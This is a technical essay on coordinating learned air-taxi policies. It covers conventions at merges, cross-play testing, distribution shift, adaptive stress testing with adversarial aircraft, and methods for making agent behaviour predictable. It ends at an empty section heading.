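A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can lower its own cost by changing alone. Suppose taxi 1 speeds up and taxi 2 slows down. Taxi 1 pays nothing, and would pay 1 if it slowed down too. Taxi 2 pays 0.01, and would pay 1 if it sped up. Neither has a reason to change, so this is an equilibrium, and so is the same arrangement with the roles swapped. These are two conventions, equally safe and equally cheap overall. (With "hold" back in the table, both taxis holding is also an equilibrium of a weak kind. Each pays 1, and neither can pay less by changing alone.)

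There is also an equilibrium in which both taxis choose at random. If taxi 2 speeds up with probability $p$, the expected costs to taxi 1 are

$$\text{speed up: } p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0=p,\qquad \text{slow down: } p\cdot 0.01+(1-p)\cdot 1=1-0.99p.$$

Taxi 1 is indifferent when these are equal, at $p=1/1.99\approx0.5025$, and the same calculation holds for taxi 2. The two then make the same choice, and fail, with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2\approx0.50$. Each taxi's expected cost is about 0.50, compared with an average of 0.005 under either convention.

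The game also shows how training picks a convention. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that each taxi speeds up, and let each taxi adjust its own probability in the direction that lowers its own cost:

$$\frac{dp_1}{dt}=1-1.99\,p_2,\quad \frac{dp_2}{dt}=1-1.99\,p_1\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d(p_1-p_2)}{dt}=1.99\,(p_1-p_2).$$

Any initial difference grows until the taxi that started out slightly more likely to speed up always does so and the other always slows down. If the taxis learn separately, the random seed alone can determine which taxi gets the right of way.

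Chen and colleagues' taxis share one network. If two of them also observe mirror images of the same situation, then $p_1$ and $p_2$ start equal and stay equal, and training moves both to 0.5025. No shared value resolves the tie more than half the time, because the chance that both taxis make the same choice, $p^2+(1-p)^2$, is never below one half. The network has to break ties using some difference between the taxis, such as distance or speed, so the convention it learns can still vary with the seed.

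Chen and colleagues remove the ambiguity by changing what a taxi observes. Each taxi checks only for taxis ahead of it, and the taxis decide in order. This makes the interaction a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The follower does best to slow down if the leader speeds up, and to speed up if the leader slows down. The leader's cost is therefore 0 if it speeds up and 0.01 if it slows down, so it speeds up, which leaves one equilibrium. Chen and colleagues report that training improved significantly with this rule.

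The rule works only if both taxis identify the same one as ahead. Because they are on separate routes, "ahead" has to mean something like "nearer the merge". If their distances to the merge differ by less than the error in their position reports, each taxi could calculate that it is ahead, and both would then speed up.

### Pairing agents that trained apart

Tests on a fleet of identical copies cannot expose a convention, because every copy follows it. The test that does is cross-play, in which an assessor trains several joint policies separately and then mixes their agents. For two agents and two trainings, A and B, the cross-play score is

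$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi_A,\pi_B)=\tfrac12\left[V(\pi_A^1,\pi_B^2)+V(\pi_B^1,\pi_A^2)\right],$$

where $V$ is the expected score and the superscript gives the agent's role. Self-play is the same formula with A and B identical. A large gap between the two means that the agents depend on conventions their partners may not share.

The test comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot talk each pull one lever. If they pull the same one, they score 1 point for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Agents trained separately usually settle on different levers and match about one time in nine. They would do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest, but agents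 never learn to choose it in ordinary training.

Hu and colleagues then used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and must give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. They trained twelve agents by one method, with different seeds and network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with each other.

More players make the problem worse. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, report these Hanabi scores for a standard algorithm with little randomness in training:

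| Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

The collapse does not show in the self-play column. The cross-play column is a severe test because every seat holds a policy from a different training run, so a four-player game mixes four conventions, while two air taxi companies at one merge would mix only two. The collapse is also avoidable, since adding more randomness in training raised the four-player cross-play score to 24.10.

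Companies write their own code, so their agents differ in more than random seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different seeds are a fair substitute for different programmers. Wolski and colleagues built 22 variants of one training method, dropped the 11 whose agents played badly even with their own partners, and paired agents from the rest in a cooperative card game called Yokai. The average score was 4.89 between seeds of the same variant (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 between variants (4.75 to 4.94). Seeds were a good substitute here, but the method tested was Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues designed to stop agents forming arbitrary conventions, and a badly built rival fleet would resemble the variants that were dropped. Wolski and colleagues also found that cross-play scores clustered around several values instead of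 one. In one variant, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the others, so a test with three or four seeds could easily have been misleading.

How well an agent plays with agents trained from other seeds is a poor guide to how well it will play with people. One of the bots that Hu and colleagues tested scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their seed. With 20 members of a board game club it averaged 9.15, and 85% of those games ended because the players had used up all their lives. If air taxis will share a corridor with human pilots, an assessor could not rely on good cross-play between seeds.

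Driving is closer to the merge than card games are. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, rewarded simulated cars for reaching a destination and penalised them for collisions and for leaving the road. The cars collided in 1.0% of cases when driving among copies of themselves and in 2.7% among replayed recordings of human traffic. Replayed cars cannot react, and some hit the learned car from behind, but the learned car was at fault in 2.1% of cases, still about twice its collision rate among copies. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on the map of a real city and traced some of the failures to the reward, which gave the cars no incentive to stop at stop signs as human drivers expect.

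The gap does not always appear. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), policies from five seeds that were moved from Boston to Singapore drove about as successfully with each other as with copies of themselves. The risk from conventions peculiar to one training run is therefore worth measuring in each system, which takes little extra work once the policies are trained.

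### Agents that learn while the others change

Centralised training is meant to reduce an instability that researchers call non-stationarity. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), standard algorithms lose the convergence guarantees they have when one agent learns alone, because under non-stationarity an agent's expected return can change even while its own policy stays fixed.

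One possible result is that learning never fully settles. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the entropy of one agent's choices as two agents learned at the same time, over 100 seeds. An entropy of 1 bit means a fair coin toss, and 0 means a fixed choice. The average fell from 1.000 to 0.866, whereas a lone learner with a fixed problem would approach zero. The standard deviation between seeds grew from 0.007 to 0.239, so some runs came much closer to a fixed choice than others. The paper treats these results as consistent with agents that keep disturbing each other, but cautions that entropy alone does not prove it.

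Training may also settle, but on different equilibria depending on the initial policies. In the game of Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is a stable equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) started ordinary policy-gradient learning from a 21 × 21 grid of initial policies, and it reached the stag equilibrium from 27.0% of them. When the agents took into account how their own behaviour would affect the other's learning, this rose to 42.6%. Earlier theory guarantees only that learning converges to a stable equilibrium if it starts close enough to one, and doesn't determine which one a random start will reach.

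The two conventions in the merging game are equally good, so within a single fleet it does no harm if the seed determines which one the agents learn. In Stag Hunt, one of the equilibria is worse for everybody. An airspace could have the same structure if every air taxi flew slowly because all the others did.

Traffic density affects how hard the training is. When Chen and colleagues allowed at most six taxis per 200-second window, learning converged after 30,000 simulated runs. With eight, the search continued for up to 120,000 runs, and without any limit most of the remaining penalty came from NMACs. A number of runs that is sufficient for light traffic may therefore be too small for heavy traffic, and the two resulting policies would then differ because one was not fully trained, regardless of the traffic in which they are tested.

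Scores among training partners are a poor way to detect any of this. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, trained two agents to compete for squares on a 10 × 10 board. After 8,000 games, one agent beat an opponent that moved at random 73.5% of the time. After 12,000 games, it won only 21.6% of the time. During this decline, its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50%, because both had specialised against each other to the same degree. This was one run of a competitive game, so little can be inferred about air taxis from the size of the drop. But for air taxis too, it is worth saving the policies at intervals during training and testing each one with a fixed set of outside partners. An engineer who chose a policy only by its score among its own copies could pick one from after such a decline.

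Results can vary between seeds even with a single agent, so a spread does not by itself show a problem between agents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2018 single-agent experiment by Henderson and colleagues in which changing only the seed produced learning curves that did not overlap. Comparing scores with different partners gives more information about the cause. If agents score well with partners from the same seed but badly with partners from other seeds, the likely cause is that they learned different conventions. If scores differ between seeds even when agents play with their own copies, the training is unstable or has reached different equilibria. If a policy gets worse with outside partners as training continues while its self-play score holds steady, the agents are over-adapting to each other.

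### New traffic and new layouts

A neural network learns from the situations it meets in training, and its output is unreliable in situations unlike those, a problem called distribution shift. In a multi-agent system, the agents create many of the situations themselves. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that replacing one partner with an independently trained one changes the distribution of trajectories, so it no longer matches the one optimised for in training. At the merge, a taxi from another company might do something unexpected and put both taxis in a situation that neither had met in training.

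Chen and colleagues examined shifts in density most closely. They note that a policy trained in crowded traffic generally performs well in lighter traffic, but the reverse may not hold. This is a reason to train near the upper end of the intended density range.

Airspace layout also affects the risk. In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei trained aircraft on two routes that crossed at a random angle, with 1 to 20 aircraft per run, then tested them on three layouts absent from training. The table shows the time in loss of separation per run for their best network, counted in one-second steps and summed over all pairs of aircraft. The columns group runs by the largest number of aircraft present at once.

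| Layout | Light traffic | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: two crossing routes | 119 (up to 5) | 1,120 (6–10) | 4,060 (11 or more) |
| Three routes merging | 0.5 (up to 5) | 13 (6–10) | 79 (11 or more) |
| Three routes merging, then a crossing | 0 (up to 5) | 37 (6–10) | 215 (11 or more) |
| Randomly generated routes | 224 (up to 3) | 1,480 (4–6) | 3,626 (7 or more) |

Time in loss of separation rises steeply with density in every layout. This is partly because there are more pairs of aircraft, 10 with 5 aircraft and 105 with 15. But the number of pairs grows only 10.5-fold, while time in loss of separation in the training layout rises 34-fold.

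The unfamiliar merges were safer than the layout used in training, but they were probably also easier. Every aircraft in them had a desired speed of 110 knots, whereas in training the desired speeds ranged from 60 to 120 knots, which produces more overtaking. So the policy transferred to a new airspace layout, but with simpler traffic. The random routes were a harder test and gave comparable figures with fewer aircraft. In those runs, an aircraft that had lost separation could leave the simulation if it slowed to a stop, which may have prevented some NMACs.

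NMACs were too rare to use for ranking the layouts. Aziz and Wei tested three separately trained copies of the network, apparently over 1,000 runs each. If each encounter was recorded as two NMACs, one per aircraft, their averages and standard deviations are consistent with seven encounters in 3,000 runs for the training layout, one for one merge layout, none for the other, and five for the random routes.

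Other networks in the study had more NMACs, and the same change of layout affected them differently. In dense traffic, a deeper version averaged 0.091 NMACs per run in the training layout and 0.177 at the merge followed by a crossing. The average for the paper's simpler baseline design fell from 0.337 to 0.023. No layout was riskier for every network, so evidence about one policy in a new airspace does not transfer to another policy. However, the averages pool three seeds, so one poorly trained network could account for much of the deeper version's result.

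To find out which shift matters, an assessor would keep the trained networks fixed and change one condition at a time, using the same departure schedules wherever possible. Aziz and Wei changed the layout and the mix of speeds together in the merging tests, so their figures don't show the separate effect of each.

### What a taxi sees, remembers and leaves to chance

Agents also fail because they lack information. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) simulated 30 airliners per run on two crossing routes. Most followed a learned policy, one changed speed at random, and some received no data about the others and held their speed. The table shows how many aircraft per run came into conflict with another.

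| Aircraft without data | Aircraft in conflict per run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 2.89 |
| 5 | 5.42 |
| 10 | 7.28 |

With ten aircraft lacking data, 5.38 of the 7.28 came from conflicts between one of them and an aircraft under the learned policy, and only 0.07 from conflicts between two aircraft under the policy. So the policy still worked between aircraft that used it, but could not make up for traffic that did not respond. The aircraft without data also held their speed, and the experiment does not show which of these two factors caused the conflicts. A run in which some aircraft receive all the data but still hold their speed would separate the two.

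Memory affects the conventions that agents form. Forkel and colleagues compared Hanabi-playing networks with memory of earlier play in the game to networks that use only the latest observation. The memoryless networks needed much more randomness in training before separately trained agents could play together. They suggest that an agent without memory has to infer its partner's meaning from a single move, so the pair relies on highly specialised signals. The separation network of Brittain and colleagues also has no memory. Its task needs less signalling than Hanabi, but cross-play between versions with and without memory would show whether memory has the same effect there.

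The risk can also depend on whether the operator samples from the network's action probabilities or always takes the most probable action (acting greedily). Suppose one taxi at the merge speeds up with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. They make the same choice 18% of the time if they sample, and never if they act greedily. But in an exact tie, a shared network might give both taxis a probability of 0.51. Sampling then fails about half the time, while acting greedily makes both taxis speed up every time. In most of the games Forkel and colleagues tried, greedy play scored much higher after training with a lot of randomness. An assessor would need results for the setting that will be used in flight, particularly for near-ties.

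### Updates after deployment

A company's risk can still change after it freezes its own networks. Whenever any company at the merge updates its policy, the other taxis face partners that none of their tests included. The same mechanism makes training unstable. This argument is based on theory and simulation, not on accident records.

A staged update shows the danger most clearly. Say the old version lets traffic from the west route go first and the new version favours the east route. Each is perfectly safe among its own copies. If a fraction $q$ of the taxis have the new version, two taxis that meet at random have different versions with probability

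$$2q(1-q).$$

The share of pairs in which only one taxi has the update is 18% when a tenth of the fleet has it and 50% when half does, and it returns to zero once the update is complete. In every such mixed pair, both taxis speed up or both slow down. Tests of the old fleet and of the new fleet would both find no problem, because all the risk would occur in the weeks when only part of the fleet has the update.

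Cross-play is again the right test, with each release treated as an unfamiliar partner and paired with every version still flying, including those of other companies. Different versions may still work well together. Forkel and colleagues found that Hanabi agents trained with different amounts of randomness were almost perfectly compatible, provided the amounts were large and close together.

### Searching for failures

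All these tests vary conditions that an engineer thought of in advance. Adaptive stress testing leaves the choice to a learning algorithm. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for airborne collision avoidance systems. The system under test stays fixed, and the search treats it as a black box. What the search controls is a disturbance $x_t$ at each step, such as sensor noise, a gust of wind or another aircraft's manoeuvre. It looks for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure:

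$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in E.$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $E$ is the set of failure states, and $p$ is the probability of the disturbance in realistic operation. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum measures how likely the whole sequence is. A sequence with one disturbance of probability 1 in 1,000 scores higher than a sequence of ten disturbances that each have probability 1 in 10, because the joint probability of the ten is 1 in 10 billion.

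Reinforcement learning can solve this if the reward has two parts. At each step the searcher receives $\log p(x_t\mid s_t)$, which penalises unlikely disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, it receives a further penalty that grows with the closest distance between the aircraft. The searcher can use this penalty to judge whether it is getting closer to a failure, which matters when almost every run ends safely.

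Guo and colleagues extended the method to many aircraft and called it MAHAST (Multi-Agent Hybrid Adaptive Stress Testing). They tested a learned separation policy of the kind described earlier, which chooses among three speed actions every 12 seconds. Some of the 30 aircraft follow this policy, and the searcher controls the others as adversaries. Each adversary observes itself and the five nearest aircraft and has the same three actions. It earns 1 point when another aircraft is within 3 nautical miles, a smaller reward between 3 and 10 nautical miles, and nothing beyond that. All the adversaries train one shared network, and their places in the traffic change at random so that they cannot memorise a fixed order.

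The table gives the average number of aircraft in conflict per run, over 200 runs, when every aircraft can see the others.

| Adversaries | Trained adversaries | Aircraft with random speeds | Conflicts between two aircraft under test (trained / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 0.18 / 0.17 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 0.34 / 0.21 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 0.17 / 0.27 |

One or two trained adversaries cause roughly 70% to 80% more failures than the same number of aircraft flying at random. With five, the trained adversaries cause barely more failures than the random aircraft. Guo and colleagues conclude that the trained adversary is consistently better. That is true of the totals, but a difference of 0.10 over 200 runs could easily be due to chance.

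The second part of MAHAST changes the environment and leaves every aircraft under the learned policy. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and next tries the one with the highest value of

$$\mu(x)+k\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted number of failures, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the prediction and $k$ sets how much the search favours the unknown. When it could vary only the minimum airspeed, the worst setting it found had 1.60 aircraft in conflict, against 1.00 for settings picked at random. When it could vary the maximum airspeed too, the figures were 5.40 and 2.60. This makes sense for a policy that can only change speed: raising the minimum and lowering the maximum takes away its room to manoeuvre.

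The hybrid search combines the two. It chooses the minimum airspeed and the number of adversaries before each run and flies the adversaries during it. Its worst case had 7.00 aircraft in conflict, compared with 4.80 for random choices. Each of these worst cases is the highest of many noisy results, so luck accounts for part of how high it is. An assessor would rerun the same setting with new traffic before drawing conclusions.

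Unlike the original formulation, MAHAST rewards only closeness, with no term for how likely the behaviour is. It can therefore find damaging behaviour, but not whether that behaviour should be expected. A single aircraft that keeps adjusting its speed to close in on its neighbours is more like sabotage than a fault in an air taxi. A safety case about ordinary operations would need the likelihood term restored.

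### Hostile partners and defences

The results matter for security because an adversarial aircraft can cause conflicts just by flying, within the same speed limits as the others and without tampering with anyone's network or sensors. One such aircraft out of 30 was enough to put an average of two aircraft per run in conflict. Adversaries may also cause conflicts between pairs of aircraft that are both following the policy under test. In nine of twelve settings where some aircraft had also lost communication, trained adversaries caused more of these conflicts than random ones did, though the numbers were small, at most 0.47 aircraft per run.

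Guo and colleagues suggest using the failures they found to improve the policy, but do not report doing so. The obvious defence is to train with a wider range of partners. Singh replaced the training opponent with a random player in 20% of games. The final win rate against a random player then averaged 77.1% over ten seeds (range 55.7% to 93.9%), compared with 21.6% in the single earlier run. However, Singh tested the agents against the same random player used in training, so the result does not show that they could cope with an unfamiliar opponent or one trained to beat them.

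Results from the board game Go are less encouraging. Tseng and colleagues reported in 2024 that some defences protected Go programs against known attacks, but none of the three they tried withstood newly trained adversaries. A policy repaired after a stress test therefore needs a new search for failures, using an adversary trained against the repaired version, because replaying the old failures would show only whether those had been fixed.

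### When a search finds nothing

A week-long search in which no taxi comes too close to another is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, and it is a different kind of evidence from a clean record in ordinary simulation. If 200 runs drawn at random from realistic traffic contain no failure, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% of runs would fail. No number of stress-test runs supports such an estimate, because the searcher chooses each run based on the result of the last.

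The probability of the most likely failure also does not give the total risk. An aircraft that makes one of three choices every 12 seconds for ten minutes has $3^{50}$, or about $7\times10^{23}$, possible sequences of actions. Even if the search found the most likely sequence that leads to a failure, and that sequence was extremely improbable, a vast number of other failure sequences could add up to a risk that matters.

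A clean result also covers only the behaviour the search could try. In MAHAST, an adversary could change its speed but could not leave its route or broadcast a false position. Even within its limits, a search may miss the worst case. Guo and colleagues' hybrid search got stuck several times at settings that were worse than their neighbours but not the worst overall.

An assessor can test how well a search finds faults by running it on a policy with a known defect, such as never yielding to traffic from the east route, and recording whether it finds the defect and how many runs it needs. A second check is to compare the search with random testing on the same budget. With one or two adversaries, MAHAST clearly beat random flying, so finding no conflict would have been meaningful evidence of safety. With five, it did hardly better than random, so finding no conflict would have been little stronger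 evidence than 200 conflict-free runs of aircraft changing speed at random.

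## Making the agents' behaviour more predictable

Operators can use partner tests and failure searches to find where a joint policy behaves badly. They can also try to reduce how much its behaviour varies. Engineers describe this as making the system more predictable, but "predictable" can refer to three different properties, and a method that improves one may not improve the others.

### Who needs to forecast what

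An assessor wants to forecast the risk level. Suppose that whenever two taxis are level at the merge, each tosses a coin and speeds up on heads. Nobody can predict what either taxi will do next, but the risk is easy to forecast. Half the time the taxis make the same choice and the conflict stays unresolved. In 95% of sets of 10,000 such encounters, the share left unresolved would fall between 49% and 51%.

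The taxis need to forecast each other's next moves. If they all share one network, always take its most probable action and have the same data, each taxi can work out what its neighbour will do by running the network from the neighbour's position. A human controller watching a screen cannot do this. Even if the taxis forecast each other well, the risk level may jump when traffic becomes denser than it was in training.

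People who work with the system also need to predict what the agents will do. If the operator publishes a rule that medical flights go first, a controller who has the flight plans knows which taxi will give way. The other taxis cannot predict this because they observe only speeds, headings and distances. No one can estimate the collision rate from the rule either.

### Entropy rate

Entropy measures how hard a choice is to forecast. If a taxi takes action $a$ with probability $p_a$, the entropy of its choice in bits is

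$$H=-\sum_a p_a\log_2 p_a.$$

An even choice between speeding up and slowing down carries 1 bit, and a 95/5 choice carries $0.95\times0.074+0.05\times4.32\approx0.29$ bits.

The entropy rate is the average entropy of each step, given the steps before it, over a long run. A taxi that decides every 12 seconds makes 50 decisions in ten minutes. At 1 bit per decision, its flight is as hard to guess as one of about $10^{15}$ equally likely flights, and at 0.29 bits that number falls to about 20,000.

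Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, apply the measure to the states an agent passes through, because those are what an observer sees:

$$\bar h^{\pi}=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}H(s_0,s_1,\dots,s_n).$$

An agent's states depend on its surroundings as well as its choices, so it can also lower its entropy rate by avoiding uncertain situations. In one test, a robot could reach its goal by crossing slippery ground, where it had a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction, or by going around it. Robots with standard training crossed the slippery ground, while those trained to be predictable consistently went around. An air taxi might similarly slow down early to avoid reaching the merge bunched up with other taxis.

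### Adding it to the training objective

Jarne Ornia and colleagues train the policy to maximise

$$V^{\pi}-k\,\bar h^{\pi},$$

where $V^\pi$ is the usual expected reward and $k$ sets how much reward the agent should give up for predictability. The difficulty is that the entropy of a step depends on the policy's own action probabilities, which change with every update. They therefore substitute the uncertainty that remains once the action is known:

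$$e(s,a)=-\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\log T(s,a,s').$$

The long-run average of $e$ is never higher than the true entropy rate, and the two are equal for a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy minimises this average, and that any deterministic policy which does so also minimises the true entropy rate. Training then repeats five steps:

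1. Run the current policy and store every state, action and next state.
2. Train a second network on these records to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. Use the logarithm of the squared prediction error as the entropy of each step.
4. Average these values to estimate the entropy rate, and learn which states tend to lead to unpredictable stretches.
5. Adjust the policy in the direction that raises reward minus $k$ times the entropy rate.

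Using the squared error this way assumes that outcomes cluster around a single value. If a neighbouring taxi will either speed up or slow down, the outcomes form two clusters, and a prediction halfway between them fits neither. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the assumption strong and note that a richer model could replace it.

The substitute also ignores randomness in the agent's own choices. A taxi alone in still air could choose its actions at random without any penalty, because each action has only one possible result. In traffic, the other taxis' moves count as part of the surroundings, so the penalty steers a taxi towards situations where its neighbours are easy to predict. This does not necessarily make the taxi easy for them to predict. The theory covers a single agent that sees the whole state, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues leave partial observation, which is normal at the merge,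 as an open problem.

### What predictability cost in the experiments

Their highway experiment trained one simulated car among other vehicles, with rewards for speed and penalties for collisions:

| | Standard training | $k=0.1$ | $k=0.5$ | $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per episode | 18.88 | 21.05 | 21.03 | 20.89 |
| Steps per episode | 24.41 | 28.56 | 29.60 | 29.61 |
| Average speed | 5.62 | 5.11 | 5.06 | 5.05 |
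| Entropy rate | −0.88 | −1.43 | −1.51 | −1.51 |

Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities such as position, so only the differences matter. The drop from −0.88 to −1.51 means the typical squared error in forecasting the next state fell by almost half. The car slowed down and stopped overtaking. It earned about 9% less reward per step at $k=1$, but its episodes lasted longer, so its total reward rose.

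At a roundabout, the same objective produced the opposite behaviour. The roundabout was the main source of uncertainty, so the car learned to cross it at a constant high speed. With a heavy weight on predictability, reward averaged about 18 per episode, compared with about 29 for a lighter weight, and episodes ended after 23 steps instead of 33. Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not report collision rates for either road, but the shorter episodes suggest that the most predictable car may have crashed more often.

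In tests on three simulated walking robots, reward fell further when the weight $k$ was larger. At $k=0.05$, average reward stayed within 9% of standard training for all three. At $k=0.5$, it fell by about 60% for two of them and 14% for the third. One of those two, a four-legged robot, kept its body within a tiny range of heights and angles, and its episodes lasted almost the full 1,000 steps. This is consistent with a robot that stays upright and hardly moves. An air taxi that hovered partway along its route would also be easy to predict, but it would not complete its trip.

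### Planning to match what others expect

Two of the same researchers worked on a method for several vehicles. Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, use a planner that compares many possible trajectories at each step, so their results do not come from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each vehicle has a model that predicts the others. It also runs the model on itself to estimate what the others expect it to do, and then minimises

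$$\sum_{j}\left[J_j+\gamma^{j}\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q_j\,\|\,p_j)\right].$$

Here $J_j$ is the ordinary cost at step $j$ of the plan, and $q_j$ and $p_j$ are probability distributions for the vehicle's planned position and the position the model predicts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures the mismatch between them, $\lambda$ is its weight, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later steps. If both distributions are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and their centres are a distance $d$ apart, the divergence is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma=20$ m, the divergence is 0.5 for a plan that puts a taxi 20 m from where others expect it, and 4.5 for one that puts it 60 m away.

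The table gives the share of 30 runs that failed. The first two tests had interacting vehicles, and the others put one car into recorded human traffic.

| Test | Failure | $\lambda=0$ | Moderate $\lambda$ | High $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane merge | Deadlock | 73.3% | 0% | 0% |
| T-junction | Deadlock | 30.0% | 0% | 0% |
| First crossing | Collision | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Second crossing | Collision | 86.6% | 0% | 23.3% |
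| Intersection | Collision | 26.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | Collision | 53.3% | 0% | 0% |

At the lane merge, each vehicle had hesitated because the other did. The penalty ended this by favouring the behaviour that the prediction model had learned from human drivers, and the merging vehicle gave way. Even with zero failures in 30 runs, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, which is far too high for passenger aircraft.

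The improvement with recorded traffic cannot have come from other drivers understanding the car better, because the recorded traffic could not react to it. Chiva Gil and colleagues explain that a car that drives more like the people in the training data also gets more accurate predictions from its own model. Putting too much weight on matching those predictions caused collisions again at the second crossing, where the average distance covered also fell from 76 m to 38 m.

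Another test shows that an observer's wrong expectation can keep an agent from reaching its goal. A robot had to reach one of two goals while an observer thought, with 70% confidence, that it was heading for the other. With a high $\lambda$, the robot moved as the observer expected. This strengthened the mistaken belief and raised the penalty for turning towards the real goal, which the robot never reached. A legible robot would instead exaggerate its turn early to correct the observer. Similarly, a taxi that the others wrongly expect to give way can either do so or show them early that it won't.

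### Priority rules, determinism and simpler policies

A fixed priority rule is the simplest way to make moves predictable. In the merging game, "the nearer taxi goes first" removes the coin-tossers' 50% failure rate, provided both taxis agree on which is nearer. Controllers can learn such a rule in seconds, and engineers can build it into training, as Chen and colleagues did when they let each taxi check only for taxis ahead of it. But the rule is inflexible, so a slow taxi that is nearer still goes first and may hold up a queue.

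A simple rule does not always produce smooth behaviour. Under Chen and colleagues' rule-based controller, one taxi kept switching between speeding up and slowing down because its distance to the taxi ahead was right at a threshold. Even someone who knew the rule would have needed a very accurate measurement of that distance to predict the taxi's next move. Under the learned policy, another taxi held a moderate speed for a while and avoided the drop to minimum speed that occurred under the rule.

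Deterministic execution is another option, and it needs no retraining. When Jarne Ornia and colleagues took the average action from their standard walking policies instead of sampling one, reward rose by roughly a quarter and the entropy rate fell for all three robots. At the merge, deterministic execution could backfire in a near-tie between identical networks.

However, robots' movements can be hard to forecast even when their policy is deterministic. In a separate comparison on three robots, an algorithm that always produces deterministic policies had the highest entropy rate on two of them. A learned model had trouble forecasting those movements, and another company's taxi would have the same trouble if it had no copy of the policy network.

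The comparison also included simpler policies, limited in how much information they could use, which might be easier for people to follow. On one running robot, a policy limited to 5 bits reached a reward of about 6,000 with an entropy rate of 2.55, while a policy trained directly for a low entropy rate reached about 11,100 with a rate of −0.02. On a hopping robot, the simpler policies matched the reward of the best entropy-trained policy but were much harder to predict. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the comparison qualitative because the simpler policies were not trained to minimise the entropy rate. Distilling a network into a decision tree is another way to simplify it, but this mainly helps with verification.

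### Announcing the next move

Taxis could also tell each other what they plan to do. In *IntNet*, Parada, Yu and Angeloudis (2026) trained cars that broadcast a summary of what they observe and their latest action probabilities. Each car then forecasts its own observations for the next two steps, works out its probable actions, and broadcasts those too.

The lane-merging test had three cars controlled by learned policies and two simulated human drivers. When the learned cars shared their intentions, all three arrived in 93.2% of episodes, compared with 66.1% for the best method that shared only observations and 10.3% without communication. The methods also differ in design, so shared intentions may not explain the whole gap. At an intersection, the share of episodes with a collision rose from zero with two cars to 5.2% with ten, compared with 15.4% with ten cars for the only other method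 tested there.

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, found a larger effect with two agents that had to reach different goals on a grid. On a 15 × 15 grid, the agents succeeded 96.5% of the time when they sent summaries of their plans, 12.2% when they invented their own messages, and never without messages. The comparison is uneven because the plan summaries could carry 24 bits and the invented messages only one. But when Hill and colleagues allowed longer invented messages, the agents almost always failed to learn.

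Looking further ahead can make coordination worse. Parada and colleagues found that cars succeeded less often at the lane merge when they forecast more than two steps ahead. *Intent-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Informative Path Planning* (2023) similarly reports that agents that shared long paths misled their teammates by replanning on the way.

Even a one-step announcement can mislead. Suppose two taxis each announce that they will speed up. Each receives the other's message and slows down instead, so the conflict remains. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (2021) calls this mismatch "message deceiving" and avoids it by making the sharing one-way, so that one taxi commits to its move and the other responds. This again requires an agreed order. Announcements also need a working radio link, and Parada and colleagues leave delayed and lost messages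 to future work.

### Training with varied partners

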